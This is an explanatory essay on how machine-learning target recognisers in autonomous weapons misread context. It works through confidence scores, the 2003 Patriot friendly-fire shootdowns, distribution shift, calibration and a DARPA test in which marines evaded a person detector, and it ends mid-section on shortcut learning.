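# How learning autonomous weapons misread context, and what they may then do

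## What it means for a learning weapon to misread a situation

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some have existed for decades. Guns that defend warships fire on anything approaching on the trajectory of a missile. Loitering munitions, which are small aircraft with a warhead, circle over an area until a sensor detects a radar signal that matches their target criteria, then dive on its source. Engineers specified in advance what those weapons would react to. In newer weapons, part of the behaviour comes from machine learning, which derives it from many examples or from practice in simulation. A learning weapon can misread a scene and attack a vehicle or person its users never meant to attack, even when the code has no bugs and no part has broken.

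A learning weapon computes a label for what its sensors detect. It misreads a situation, in a loose sense of the word, when the label is false, or true but irrelevant, and the weapon acts on it.

International forums have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but the working definitions are similar. Under the US definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further input, even if an operator can override it (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Sari (2026) points out that the US directive containing this definition requires an operator to be a person, so a second program that checks the first is no substitute. In Geneva, a group of governmental experts has been drafting rules under a UN weapons convention. Its December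 2025 draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), adds that a weapon can still be autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. A soldier who sends out a drone to hunt armoured vehicles has therefore launched an autonomous weapon, because the drone picks the vehicle. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* treats this capacity to select targets as the core of the definition and as what separates an autonomous weapon from a decision-support system, which gives people information and leaves the decision to them.

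A weapon can be autonomous without learning. Laura Nolan, a software engineer who left Google over its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, discussed two examples with a House of Lords committee studying AI in weapons (*Corrected oral evidence*, 29 June 2023). She agreed that an anti-personnel mine is autonomous without any AI, and said that the Harpy, a loitering munition, hardly uses AI either.

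### How a recogniser learns

*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes machine learning as training a statistical model on data, usually a great deal of it, so that the model gives useful output on new data. To train a weapon to recognise vehicles, developers typically collect images and have people label each one as, for example, a tank, lorry or tractor. The model is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which typically start at random values. A training program feeds in an image, compares the formula's answer with the label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this, often millions of times, until the answers on the labelled images are mostly right. Nobody gives the model a definition of a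 tank. The result is a set of numbers, and UNIDIR warned in 2016 that even the people who run such a system do not fully understand the logic it has learned.

People still make choices throughout the process. Taniel Yusef, a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk who, like Nolan, was active in the campaign against "killer robots", told the Lords that these include which data to use, how to classify and label them, and where to set the boundaries between classes. She said that two people who label the same material differently can each report 80 per cent accuracy but mean different things by it.

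Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield and another long-standing campaigner, would rather drop the word "learning". He told the same committee three weeks earlier, in the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 8 June, that the technique is statistical pattern recognition, or more exactly parameter estimation. A weapon has to be trained away from the battlefield, because training may take millions of attempts and people would die in them. Developers then test the result on examples they held back, but these can be new to the system and still be the same kind of example it trained on. A chess program trained on many games can handle a game it has never met because the board and the rules are the same. In war the conditions are not fixed, and the opponent looks for ways to trick the system. Engineers call a difference between the conditions of training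 and those of use distribution shift. A related problem is the shortcut feature, a detail of the training images that happened to go with the right answer but has no necessary link to it.

Learning can stop before the weapon enters service or continue afterwards. If it stops, the parameters are frozen, so the same image always yields the same scores and the test results remain true of the weapon. If it continues, the parameters change with whatever the weapon encounters, and the test results eventually no longer describe it. Richard Moyes, who runs the weapons-law organisation Article 36, thought a weapon would be plainly incompatible with effective control if it continued to learn its target profile (the set of sensed features it treats as a target) in operation. In 2023, he was not sure that any existing weapon was beyond control in this way.

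### From sensor to release

Moyes's description of the basic mechanism fits both old and new weapons. A commander deploys the weapon in an area. After that, exactly where and when it applies force depends on its sensors detecting something that matches its stored profile. In a learning weapon, matching takes several steps, and people can intervene at some of them.

| Step | What happens | Where a person may intervene |
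|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A camera, radar or heat sensor turns the scene into numbers | Before launch, by choosing the area and the hours of operation |
| Classification | The recogniser computes a raw score for each class it has learned | During development, by choosing the classes, the images and the labels |
| Confidence score | A formula converts the raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1 | In some designs, an operator watches the result on a screen |
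| Engagement rule | Software checks the label against the target profile and the score against a threshold | Before launch, by setting the profile and the threshold |
| Release | The weapon fires, or dives | At the last moment, by approving or cancelling, if the design and the radio link allow it |

Much of the debate concerns the bottom row. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon waits for their approval, and "on the loop" if the weapon will attack unless they stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "in the loop" to weapons the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous, and "on the loop" to those it calls operator-supervised.

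A veto helps only if someone uses it in time. Nolan told the Lords that people are extremely poor at supervising machines that are usually right, because the job is so boring. They also tend to accept a machine's output over other evidence, a habit psychologists call automation bias. As an example, she said she had put a bug into her own code the week before by accepting a change ChatGPT suggested. UNIDIR adds that there may be no veto at all, because a commander who wants surprise may prefer radio silence to a link that lets an operator watch the weapon and shut it down.

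### An ambulance with a score of 0.84

UNIDIR asks how designers could ensure that a weapon permitted to attack any unidentified moving vehicle would detect that the situation had changed when an ambulance or a bus full of civilians appeared.

Suppose that a recogniser has three classes: armoured vehicle, lorry and tractor. An ambulance comes into view, and the recogniser gives it raw scores of 4 for armoured vehicle, 2 for lorry and 1 for tractor. Raw scores have no unit and no upper limit, so most recognisers convert them with a formula called softmax:

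confidence in a class = e^(score of that class) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all classes

The constant e is about 2.718. Raising it to the powers 4, 2 and 1 gives about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each by the total gives confidence scores of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the engagement rule is to attack armoured vehicles at 0.8 or above, the ambulance's score of 0.84 as an armoured vehicle meets the threshold, and the weapon fires on it.

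The arithmetic is correct, but softmax divides a total of 1 among only the classes it has, which include neither "ambulance" nor "none of these". The formula also depends only on the gaps between the raw scores, so scores of 0, −2 and −3 give the same 0.84. An object that hardly resembles anything in the training set can therefore get as high a figure as a clear picture of a tank. The figure would be a fair estimate of the chance of being right only if somebody had checked, on the sort of scene the weapon now faces, that about 84 in 100 objects scored at 0.84 were labelled correctly.

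Training alone does not fix this. A common penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the confidence given to the correct class. If the model identifies a real armoured vehicle with a confidence of 0.84, the penalty is 0.17. At a confidence of 0.04, the penalty rises to about 3.2, and training changes the parameters sharply. But if the training set contained no ambulances, training never adjusted the parameters in response to one.

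Three obvious repairs would each help somewhat. The developers could add ambulances as a fourth class. If the same vehicle then scored 5 as an ambulance, the confidence in "armoured vehicle" would drop to 0.26 and the weapon would not fire. But adding classes only works for objects the developers thought of and could find pictures of. They could instead raise the threshold to 0.9. This would spare the ambulance, but the weapon would also stop firing at tanks it identified with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, and it would still fire at the next ambulance if its confidence were 0.95. Yusef made the general point that shifting a decision boundary moves things into or out of the target class, and that the shift can be quite arbitrary. The developers could also add a separate check that rejects unfamiliar images, which would help only when the check detected that an image was unfamiliar.

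Yusef's own example was a classifier that labelled a picture of a cat as "dog". It turned the picture's pixels into a score for each of its three classes, cat, dog and ship, and chose the class with the highest score. Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions, Lords told* presents this as a test she had run, but she told the committee that it was a diagram she had borrowed from GitHub, the code-sharing site. The example therefore explains how such an error arises, but not how often it does. She also said that a coder draws the line between the classes. But in the method she was describing, the support vector machine, a fitting procedure finds the line from labelled examples, and the coder chooses the procedure and its settings. Her main point still holds, which is that the classes could as well have been called drone, aircraft carrier and woodlouse, because the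 program uses the names only as labels.

Lord Sarfraz objected that he had recently mistaken a dog for a cat himself. Yusef replied, "I assume you did not shoot it." This is a good answer, but it doesn't resolve his objection, because soldiers misidentify things too. What matters for policy is who does so more often and with what consequences. One difference is that a soldier's mistake is usually his own, whereas copies of one recogniser share their parameters and so will all give the same image the same wrong label.

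### Four kinds of context

A better recogniser would have identified the ambulance correctly, but even perfect recognition would not prevent other misreadings. The context of an attack is the set of facts around an object or person that decide what it is, what it is doing and whether anyone may attack it, and many of those facts do not appear in any image. It helps to separate four questions: what the object is, what the people are doing, whether they are lawful targets at this moment, and what the mission is for.

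Even the identity of an object can depend on its surroundings. Sharkey mentioned loitering munitions that home in on radar. They find the radar reliably enough, but their designers assumed that a radar of that type belongs to an anti-aircraft battery, when it might be on the roof of a hospital.

As an example of judging what people are doing, Sharkey told the committee about US marines in Afghanistan who had caught a number of insurgents in an alleyway and raised their guns to shoot. When the marines noticed that the men were carrying a coffin, they lowered their guns, took off their helmets, bowed their heads and let them pass. Sharkey said an autonomous weapon would probably have killed all the insurgents.

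The weapon could be trained to spare people who carry coffins, but he pointed out that then "all insurgents would be carrying coffins." The exception has to be simple enough to train, which also makes it easy to fake. Insurgents who heard of the marines' restraint could exploit it in the same way. But marines who have been fooled once can check more carefully who is walking in the next funeral and whether anyone is weeping, while a weapon with frozen parameters will keep sparing people who carry coffins until somebody notices and retrains it.

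The story is weak evidence because Sharkey gave no date, unit or source, no autonomous weapon was present, and he was guessing at what one would have done. In his telling the men were insurgents, so a recogniser that labelled them as insurgents would have been correct. The marines also saw that the men were at a funeral, and decided not to kill them then. Sharkey did not claim that the law required the marines to hold their fire, and perhaps it did not, since a fighter at a funeral has neither surrendered nor been wounded.

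Legal status is even harder to sense. Moyes told the Lords that whether a person is a lawful target does not depend on any physical characteristic a sensor could detect, and that even carrying a gun does not settle it. Yusef added that a person's status can change in an instant. A deal at the United Nations can change it without altering anything in the camera's view.

The purpose of a mission is the part of the context that a weapon is least able to sense. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, a rule known as proportionality. Nolan argued that a weapon cannot apply this rule because it has no way to determine the military advantage. The value of destroying a tank depends on the commander's plan. She gave the example of a tank column that is better left alone until it has driven into a ravine. A commander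 could load a value into the weapon before launch, but that value would be the commander's judgement, and it would start to go out of date as soon as it was loaded.

She also said that even the most advanced AI needs a script for what to do in which context, and that machine learning is mostly confined to sensing. This described the systems of June 2023 and may not hold for later ones. The argument about military value does not depend on the state of the art in the same way, because it concerns information that stays at headquarters. Her description also does not apply to weapons that work within sight of their crew, since, as she noted, the people beside a missile-defence battery can look out of the window.

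Not everyone on the committee was persuaded. Lord Houghton of Richmond suggested to the witnesses that navies already delegate the defence of ships to machines, and that they might safely delegate more, step by step, as the technology improves. In the later debate on the committee's findings, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), one member called some of the expert witnesses "technical doom-mongers" and complained that others had turned a practical problem of battlefield management into an ethical puzzle. Sharkey, Moyes, Nolan and Yusef all belonged to or worked with the campaign for new limits on these weapons, which is a reason to treat their claims with some caution. Readers can check their account of the mechanism for themselves, as they can the softmax sum, but they can't check the forecasts of how weapons would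 behave in the same way.

### When nothing has broken

The ambulance's score of 0.84 is an unorthodox output, meaning a classification that follows from what the system learned but that its designers and users would not have expected. The camera and the formula both worked, and the rule fired at the threshold somebody had set, so the output was not a malfunction.

UNIDIR's vocabulary is more useful here. Its paper adopts the 2012 US directive's broad definition of failure, which includes any "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". The listed causes include malfunction, human error, coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. A system that has failed may still be running, but in a very altered way. An accident is a failure that leads to unintended harm to humans. Because these weapons are built to do harm, UNIDIR specifies that harm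 is unintended if it affects people nobody intended to harm, or if it happens at a time or place nobody intended. If the drone destroys an ambulance, it has failed, and the failure is also an accident if the crew is inside.

The coffin case is hard to fit into this definition. If a weapon given a profile of armed insurgents had fired into that alley, it would have performed as designed. Whether it performed as intended depends on whose intention counts, the designer's or that of the officer who would have bowed his head. This matters afterwards because an inquiry looking for a fault may not find one. Yusef told the Lords she was terrified of a case in which people on the ground report dead civilians but the weapon's record shows that the target was a military base, with calculations to support it. She said the calculations would be right because the coders had done their job, "but it will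 not be right on the ground."

Such cases can also happen without learning, though learning makes them harder to foresee. Nolan retold a story from Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, about two navy pilots who were ferrying aircraft to another base and used the flight for an exercise. One of them was to fire a dummy missile. When he selected its tube and fired, a simple automatic device on his aircraft detected that something was blocking the tube and switched to another, which released a live missile. The switch would have helped in combat, but the device had no way to distinguish combat from practice.

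## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: misreading without learning

Patriot is the US Army's main air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies them, and its launchers fire interceptor missiles at those classified as hostile. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets and killed three airmen. Engineers had written Patriot's classification rules, and none were learned from data. The two shootdowns therefore serve as a baseline for what can go wrong in a weapon without machine learning.

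Patriot can run in semi-automatic mode, where an operator must authorise each shot, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American missile shield of the 1970s built for the opening salvo of a nuclear war, when commanders would have accepted almost any risk. Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, recalls that the Army's original guidance was not to use the automatic mode. That changed in 1991 because Iraq's Scuds, like other ballistic missiles, arrived too fast for people to work through each step of an engagement.

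In 2003, Patriot's assigned role was to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on signals from radars like Patriot's.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed an RAF Tornado at about 18,000 feet. The aircraft was returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun its descent to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The missile killed both men aboard, the pilot and the navigator, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Flight Lieutenant Kevin Barry Main and Flight Lieutenant David Rhys Williams killed*.

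The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF Board of Inquiry. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an electronic challenge and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed.

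Patriot's computer produced the symbol by applying its criteria for hostile missiles, including flight profile and the lack of a reply to the challenge. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a jet coming down to land met them. The Board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. As with the threshold in the ambulance example, tighter criteria might have missed some real missiles.

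Identification friend or foe (IFF) should still have saved the Tornado. In this radio exchange, a ground station sends a coded challenge and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. An answer confirms a friend, but a missing answer proves little, because neither an enemy missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder will answer. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF before engine start, and there is evidence that the navigator checked the switches in flight. Yet the Board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the Patriot battery had not loaded it. The Board counted the missing code as a contributory factor, though it might have made no difference if the Tornado's whole transponder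 had lost power.

Other units might have recognised the aircraft, but the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery because their own battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Board thought that a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew identify a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. It described the battery's operation as "autonomous", meaning that it was cut off from other units, not that a machine was firing by itself.

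Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had focused on generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. According to an Army briefing described in *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003), Patriot's control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had weakened. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Board put the time available at about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. Neither explains the difference, and they may have counted from different moments.

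The American and British findings differ in emphasis. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and listed Patriot's criteria and rules of engagement alongside the transponder. The British account is more convincing because transponders sometimes fail, and a rule that treats a missing reply as a sign of hostility can then lead a crew to fire on a friendly aircraft.

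### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone returned it to ready. On 2 April, ten days later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The two accounts of the incident do not match.

*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) gives Central Command's account. A battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified its command centre, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and decided it was under attack. The matching reports made the operators at all three sites more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The published summary did not explain how anyone had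 mistaken a plane for a much faster missile.

In Hawley's later version, nobody meant to fire. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion level gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot in the heat of the moment. Hawley believes the interceptor then switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and locked on to the F/A-18 because it was nearby.

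Hawley's version explains more, and he led the Army's follow-up study of the shootdowns. But in 2007 he had written that Patriot misclassified the jet itself as a ballistic missile, which is closer to Central Command's version. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, corresponded with Hawley about the case. Scharre wrote in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that it was still unknown why the missile homed in on the jet.

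If the later version is right, the F/A-18 case was closer to an autonomous attack than the Tornado case, in which a crew chose to fire. A new safeguard would also have contributed to the accident. The standby order was supposed to give commanders a second look, but it meant that ordering a battery in automatic mode to "ready" had the same effect as ordering it to fire.

The Air Force then withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and the units fired no more missiles in that campaign. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command said it would discipline no one.

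### Two errors in 41,000 flights

Of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the campaign, nine were against real missiles and two were against friendly jets, an error rate of 18 per cent. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in a region with some 60 Patriot batteries, and the Defense Science Board estimated that this created millions of opportunities for Patriot to misidentify a friendly aircraft.

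If Patriot had had two million opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, and had done so once in a million, it would have produced two false targets. With only nine real missiles in the sky, two of its 11 engagements would have been against friendly aircraft, which is what happened. So a classifier that is almost never wrong can still be wrong in a large share of its attacks if almost everything in range is harmless. The same arithmetic applies to a learned recogniser. The Board concluded that a largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to a sky in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to 1.

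Machine learning would have replaced only one of the things that went wrong in 2003, the classification criteria. The silent transponder, the missing radio links, the crew's habit of trusting the screen and the confusion over modes would all have remained.

### One flaw in many copies

Scharre used the shootdowns in a broader argument about operational risk, which depends on how much damage a weapon can do before somebody stops it. He compared three weapons that could use the same radar-seeking sensor and make the same error, but that differ in flight time and ammunition. The HARM, an anti-radiation missile that a pilot fires at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes and can hit only one wrong target. The Harpy can also hit only one, but it searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it has more chances to find a wrong target. A hypothetical drone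 with several missiles, flying for 8 to 24 hours without anyone approving its shots, could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

Copies of an autonomous weapon usually share the same software flaws, so a whole fleet could fail in the same way before anyone intervened. Scharre thought it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would all make exactly the same mistake. So even if autonomous weapons erred less often than people, their worst failures could be far worse.

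The Patriot cases give this argument some support. CBS-11 News (2004), whose reporter was embedded with a Patriot battery during the war, found evidence that friendly aircraft showed up on Patriot radars as incoming missiles, so the problem probably went beyond the batteries that fired. But the 60 batteries did not each shoot down a friendly aircraft, because copies of a flawed weapon fail together only if they all meet the conditions that trigger the flaw, and a jet with a dead transponder descending towards a Patriot radar is rare. Scharre's worry is more serious if an enemy discovers those conditions and creates them on purpose, a case he also considers.

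Scharre's point about human variety is weaker than it looks. In Central Command's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, operators at three sites made the same mistake almost simultaneously, and each site's report made the others more confident. Military training is partly meant to make people respond alike. People did eventually intervene, as he wants, when the Air Force stopped the firing after two shootdowns. But that took ten days, and the first attempt to prevent a repeat had failed.

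### Normal accidents

Scharre drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts can interact in ways that nobody foresaw and operators can't observe. Tight coupling, as UNIDIR explains it, means there is no slack between two parts, so what happens in one directly affects the other. When a system has both properties, small faults combine in unexpected ways and people have no time to work out what is going on. Such accidents are "normal" in the sense that they follow from how the system is built, though they can still be rare.

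The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the indicator light that would have shown it. A pressure-release valve then opened and failed to close, and its indicator light failed too. All this happened within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one. Scharre regards the Patriot shootdowns as the same kind of accident. The Tornado would have survived if any one of the classification, the IFF or the crew had worked as intended, but all three failed.

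Some complex, tightly coupled systems nevertheless have long safe records. Scharre acknowledges that accidents in commercial aviation and nuclear power are rare, and that nuclear power has become much safer since Three Mile Island. He is right that rare accidents still happen eventually, but a theory that predicts an accident at some unspecified time fits almost any safety record, and a commander deciding whether to switch on a weapon needs to know how often accidents happen. The safety record of airlines may not carry over to weapons either, because airlines fly every day and can learn from small failures, and usually nobody is trying to deceive their instruments. A Patriot battery seldom fights, and when it does, an enemy may try to deceive it.

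Patriot is also a doubtful example of an unforeseeable accident. Hawley found that tests had already shown the system misclassifying tracks, but this information never reached operator training. The Defense Science Board noted that IFF had performed poorly in many exercises and was "puzzled" that the problem had never received a robust fix. Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992. Nobody could have predicted the exact combination of faults on the night of the Tornado shootdown, but people already knew about several of them, so the accident looks more like the result of neglect than of an unavoidable property of complex systems.

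The same factors still cause shootdowns. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and missed the other. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy's investigators found the incident entirely avoidable, and describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

### Rewriting the rule

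After an accident, engineers can read a written rule and change it. People had programmed Patriot's criteria, so the RAF Board could judge them too broad and programmers could narrow them. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) listed software changes to improve how Patriot identified and classified airborne objects, along with satellite radio for battalion command posts.

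These changes did not solve the problem quickly. The Army tested a new version of the software, intended to correct many of the deficiencies of 2003. Hawley found that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent", as were conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections.

A learned classifier's rule for "anti-radiation missile" would be spread over thousands or millions of parameters, so engineers would have no list of criteria to narrow. They would not usually find a single parameter that represented the angle of descent or the silent transponder. They could add recordings of descending Tornados to the training data and retrain the classifier, but this would change many parameters at once and might cause errors in cases it had classified correctly, so they would have to repeat the tests.

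A flaw in a neural network would also be harder to find before an accident. An engineer who read Patriot's criteria before the war could have worked out that the system would classify a descending jet with a dead transponder as a missile. With a neural network, somebody would have had to think of that case and test it. Scharre cites an experiment in which image classifiers identified animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence, in pictures that looked to people like static or wavy lines.

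## Two American tests of image recognition that failed outside their training conditions

Researchers had generated those pictures of static and wavy lines to fool a classifier, but two American military tests went wrong with much more ordinary material. In one, a missile recogniser failed after its data began to come from a different angle. In the other, eight marines approached a person detector undetected, two of them by somersaulting. Unlike Patriot's recogniser, both of these had learned from data. Neither account mentions a weapon connected to them.

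### Missiles from a new angle

Major General Daniel Simpson, who worked on intelligence and surveillance at Air Force headquarters, described the missile test in late 2021. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported his remarks, and Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) also covered the story on 13 December. An experimental target recogniser did well when it had to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. Simpson said it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

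Simpson added that the program was confident of being right 90 per cent of the time. That figure was the program's own estimate, not a measured result. Defense One gives no accuracy figure for the original conditions, so the size of the fall to 25 per cent is unknown. The story also omits the program's name, the type of sensor, the number of images and what counted as an accurate answer. The 25 per cent could mean that the program missed three in every four missiles, or that most of its detections were other objects, such as fuel lorries. Military Times later wrote that the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", but Defense One describes a test with a second sensor, not use in the field.

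The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, and any one of these changes might have caused most of the failure. Public research has the same problem. According to *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026), even modern detectors lose accuracy when they move to a new region, and the standard test sets can't show why because too many things differ between the images.

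Distribution shift is a change between training and use in the probability distribution P(X, Y), where X is the image and Y its correct label. Training reduces the average error on examples from the training distribution, but it puts no limit on the error for images that the distribution almost never produces. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors that move between settings, distinguishes several kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the images change but the correct label for any given image does not. In label shift, some classes become more or less common, or new ones appear. In contextual shift, objects appear at other sizes, in other surroundings or closer together. Simpson's new sensor and angle look like covariate shift, and the move from one missile to several looks like contextual shift. Patriot's crews faced a human version of label shift in 2003, when they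 had trained to face many missiles but instead encountered many friendly aircraft.

Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, calls an algorithm brittle if it cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. She told Defense One that this happens when the training data contain too much from one vantage point and too little from others. Simpson also blamed the data and said the result was not the algorithm's fault. That fairly explains the wrong answers, but it doesn't excuse the high scores. An army will always meet conditions its training data did not cover, and it needs scores that drop when that happens.

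### What a score of 0.9 ought to mean

A recogniser is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right:

P(correct | score = p) = p

If a system gave 100 detections a score of 0.9 each and 25 were right, the score would exceed the actual accuracy by 65 percentage points. These counts are invented to fit Simpson's two percentages. A weapon with the 0.8 threshold from the ambulance example would accept all 100 detections, and 75 of its attacks would be on the wrong thing.

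Engineers often summarise calibration in a single figure for a whole test set. They sort the detections into bands by score, find the gap between the average score and the share of correct answers in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of detections. This average can hide large errors in a small group of detections. Suppose that a test set contains 1,000 detections scored at 0.9. Of these, 900 are from a familiar angle, and 810 of those are right. The other 100 are from overhead, and 25 are right. Overall, 835 of the 1,000 are right, so the gap is 6.5 points. That figure alone would suggest that the scores were slightly too high, although the scores for the overhead detections were 65 points too high.

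Engineers could fit a correction that lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.25. But they would need labelled examples from the new angle, and the same correction would make the scores far too low at the old angle. It also wouldn't make the recogniser better at finding missiles.

### Eight marines and a robot

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for experimental technology, ran the second test as part of its Squad X programme. According to DARPA's *Squad X Core Technologies*, the programme aims to make infantry squads more aware of their surroundings without weighing them down. Scharre describes the test in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and his source is Phil Root, the deputy director of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office.

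Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* reports that a squad of marines spent six days walking around in front of a robot to train its person detector. On the seventh day, eight marines tried to reach the robot and touch it without being detected, and the detector found none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two more hid under a cardboard box, and Root recalled hearing them giggle the whole time. Another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked.

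Business Insider quotes Scharre's explanation that the detector had learned to recognise only people walking. This is a reasonable guess, but it isn't based on an analysis of the network. In six days of training data, nearly every marine would have appeared as an upright outline with a head on top and two moving legs, so the network's parameters could have come to depend on that outline. A somersault removes the upright outline but leaves the whole person in view. The cardboard box is a different problem because it may hide the person completely, in which case even a perfect person detector that looked at one image at a time would be right to label it a box.

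A human sentry would also see a box, but he knows that boxes don't cross a field by themselves and that trees don't get closer, and he has been told that someone may try to sneak up on him. He is also watching for anyone approaching, whereas DARPA's detector computed whether part of the scene looked like a person. A simple motion alarm might have caught the box and the tree, but passing dogs would have set it off too.

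The story is second-hand, and Business Insider could not establish when the test took place. Neither outlet reports whether the detector would have found a marine who walked up normally on the seventh day. Without that comparison, it is hard to be sure that the tricks caused the misses. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not show what AI could do in 2023.

### Missed targets and false targets

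The marines were missed targets: real people whom the detector did not find. A false target is the opposite error, a detection where there is no target. Engineers measure the two separately:

recall = real targets detected ÷ all real targets

precision = real targets detected ÷ everything detected

The detector's recall on the seventh day was 0 out of 8. Its precision that day is undefined because it detected nobody. Raising the threshold, as in the ambulance example, usually improves precision and lowers recall.

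Only false targets directly cause unintended engagements. A weapon that overlooks an enemy soldier doesn't fire at him, which may badly harm its own side but kills no bystander. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives an example of the more dangerous error. In October 2020, an executive of a military sensor company showed a video of a targeting algorithm and boasted that it could distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the same video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking in a car park as identical targets.

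Missed detections can still lead to deaths when people use a detector to check that an area is empty. Arthur Holland Michel, then a researcher at UNIDIR, gave Popular Science the example of a reconnaissance drone that, because of bad data, rates the chance of civilians in a target area as very low. The soldiers who act on this rating wouldn't know it was faulty and might have no time to check. The marines' test would be much more worrying if the robot's job had been to confirm that nobody was there before an artillery strike.

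### Animals at new sites and vehicles in strange poses

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of a single problem, reliance on shortcut features, which they named shortcut learning.

People often illustrate this kind of failure with a story that has no confirmed source and is therefore not evidence. In the story, the US Army trains a network to find tanks in photographs. The network seems to work perfectly, but then somebody notices that all the tank pictures came from cloudy days and the others from sunny ones, so it had learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks.

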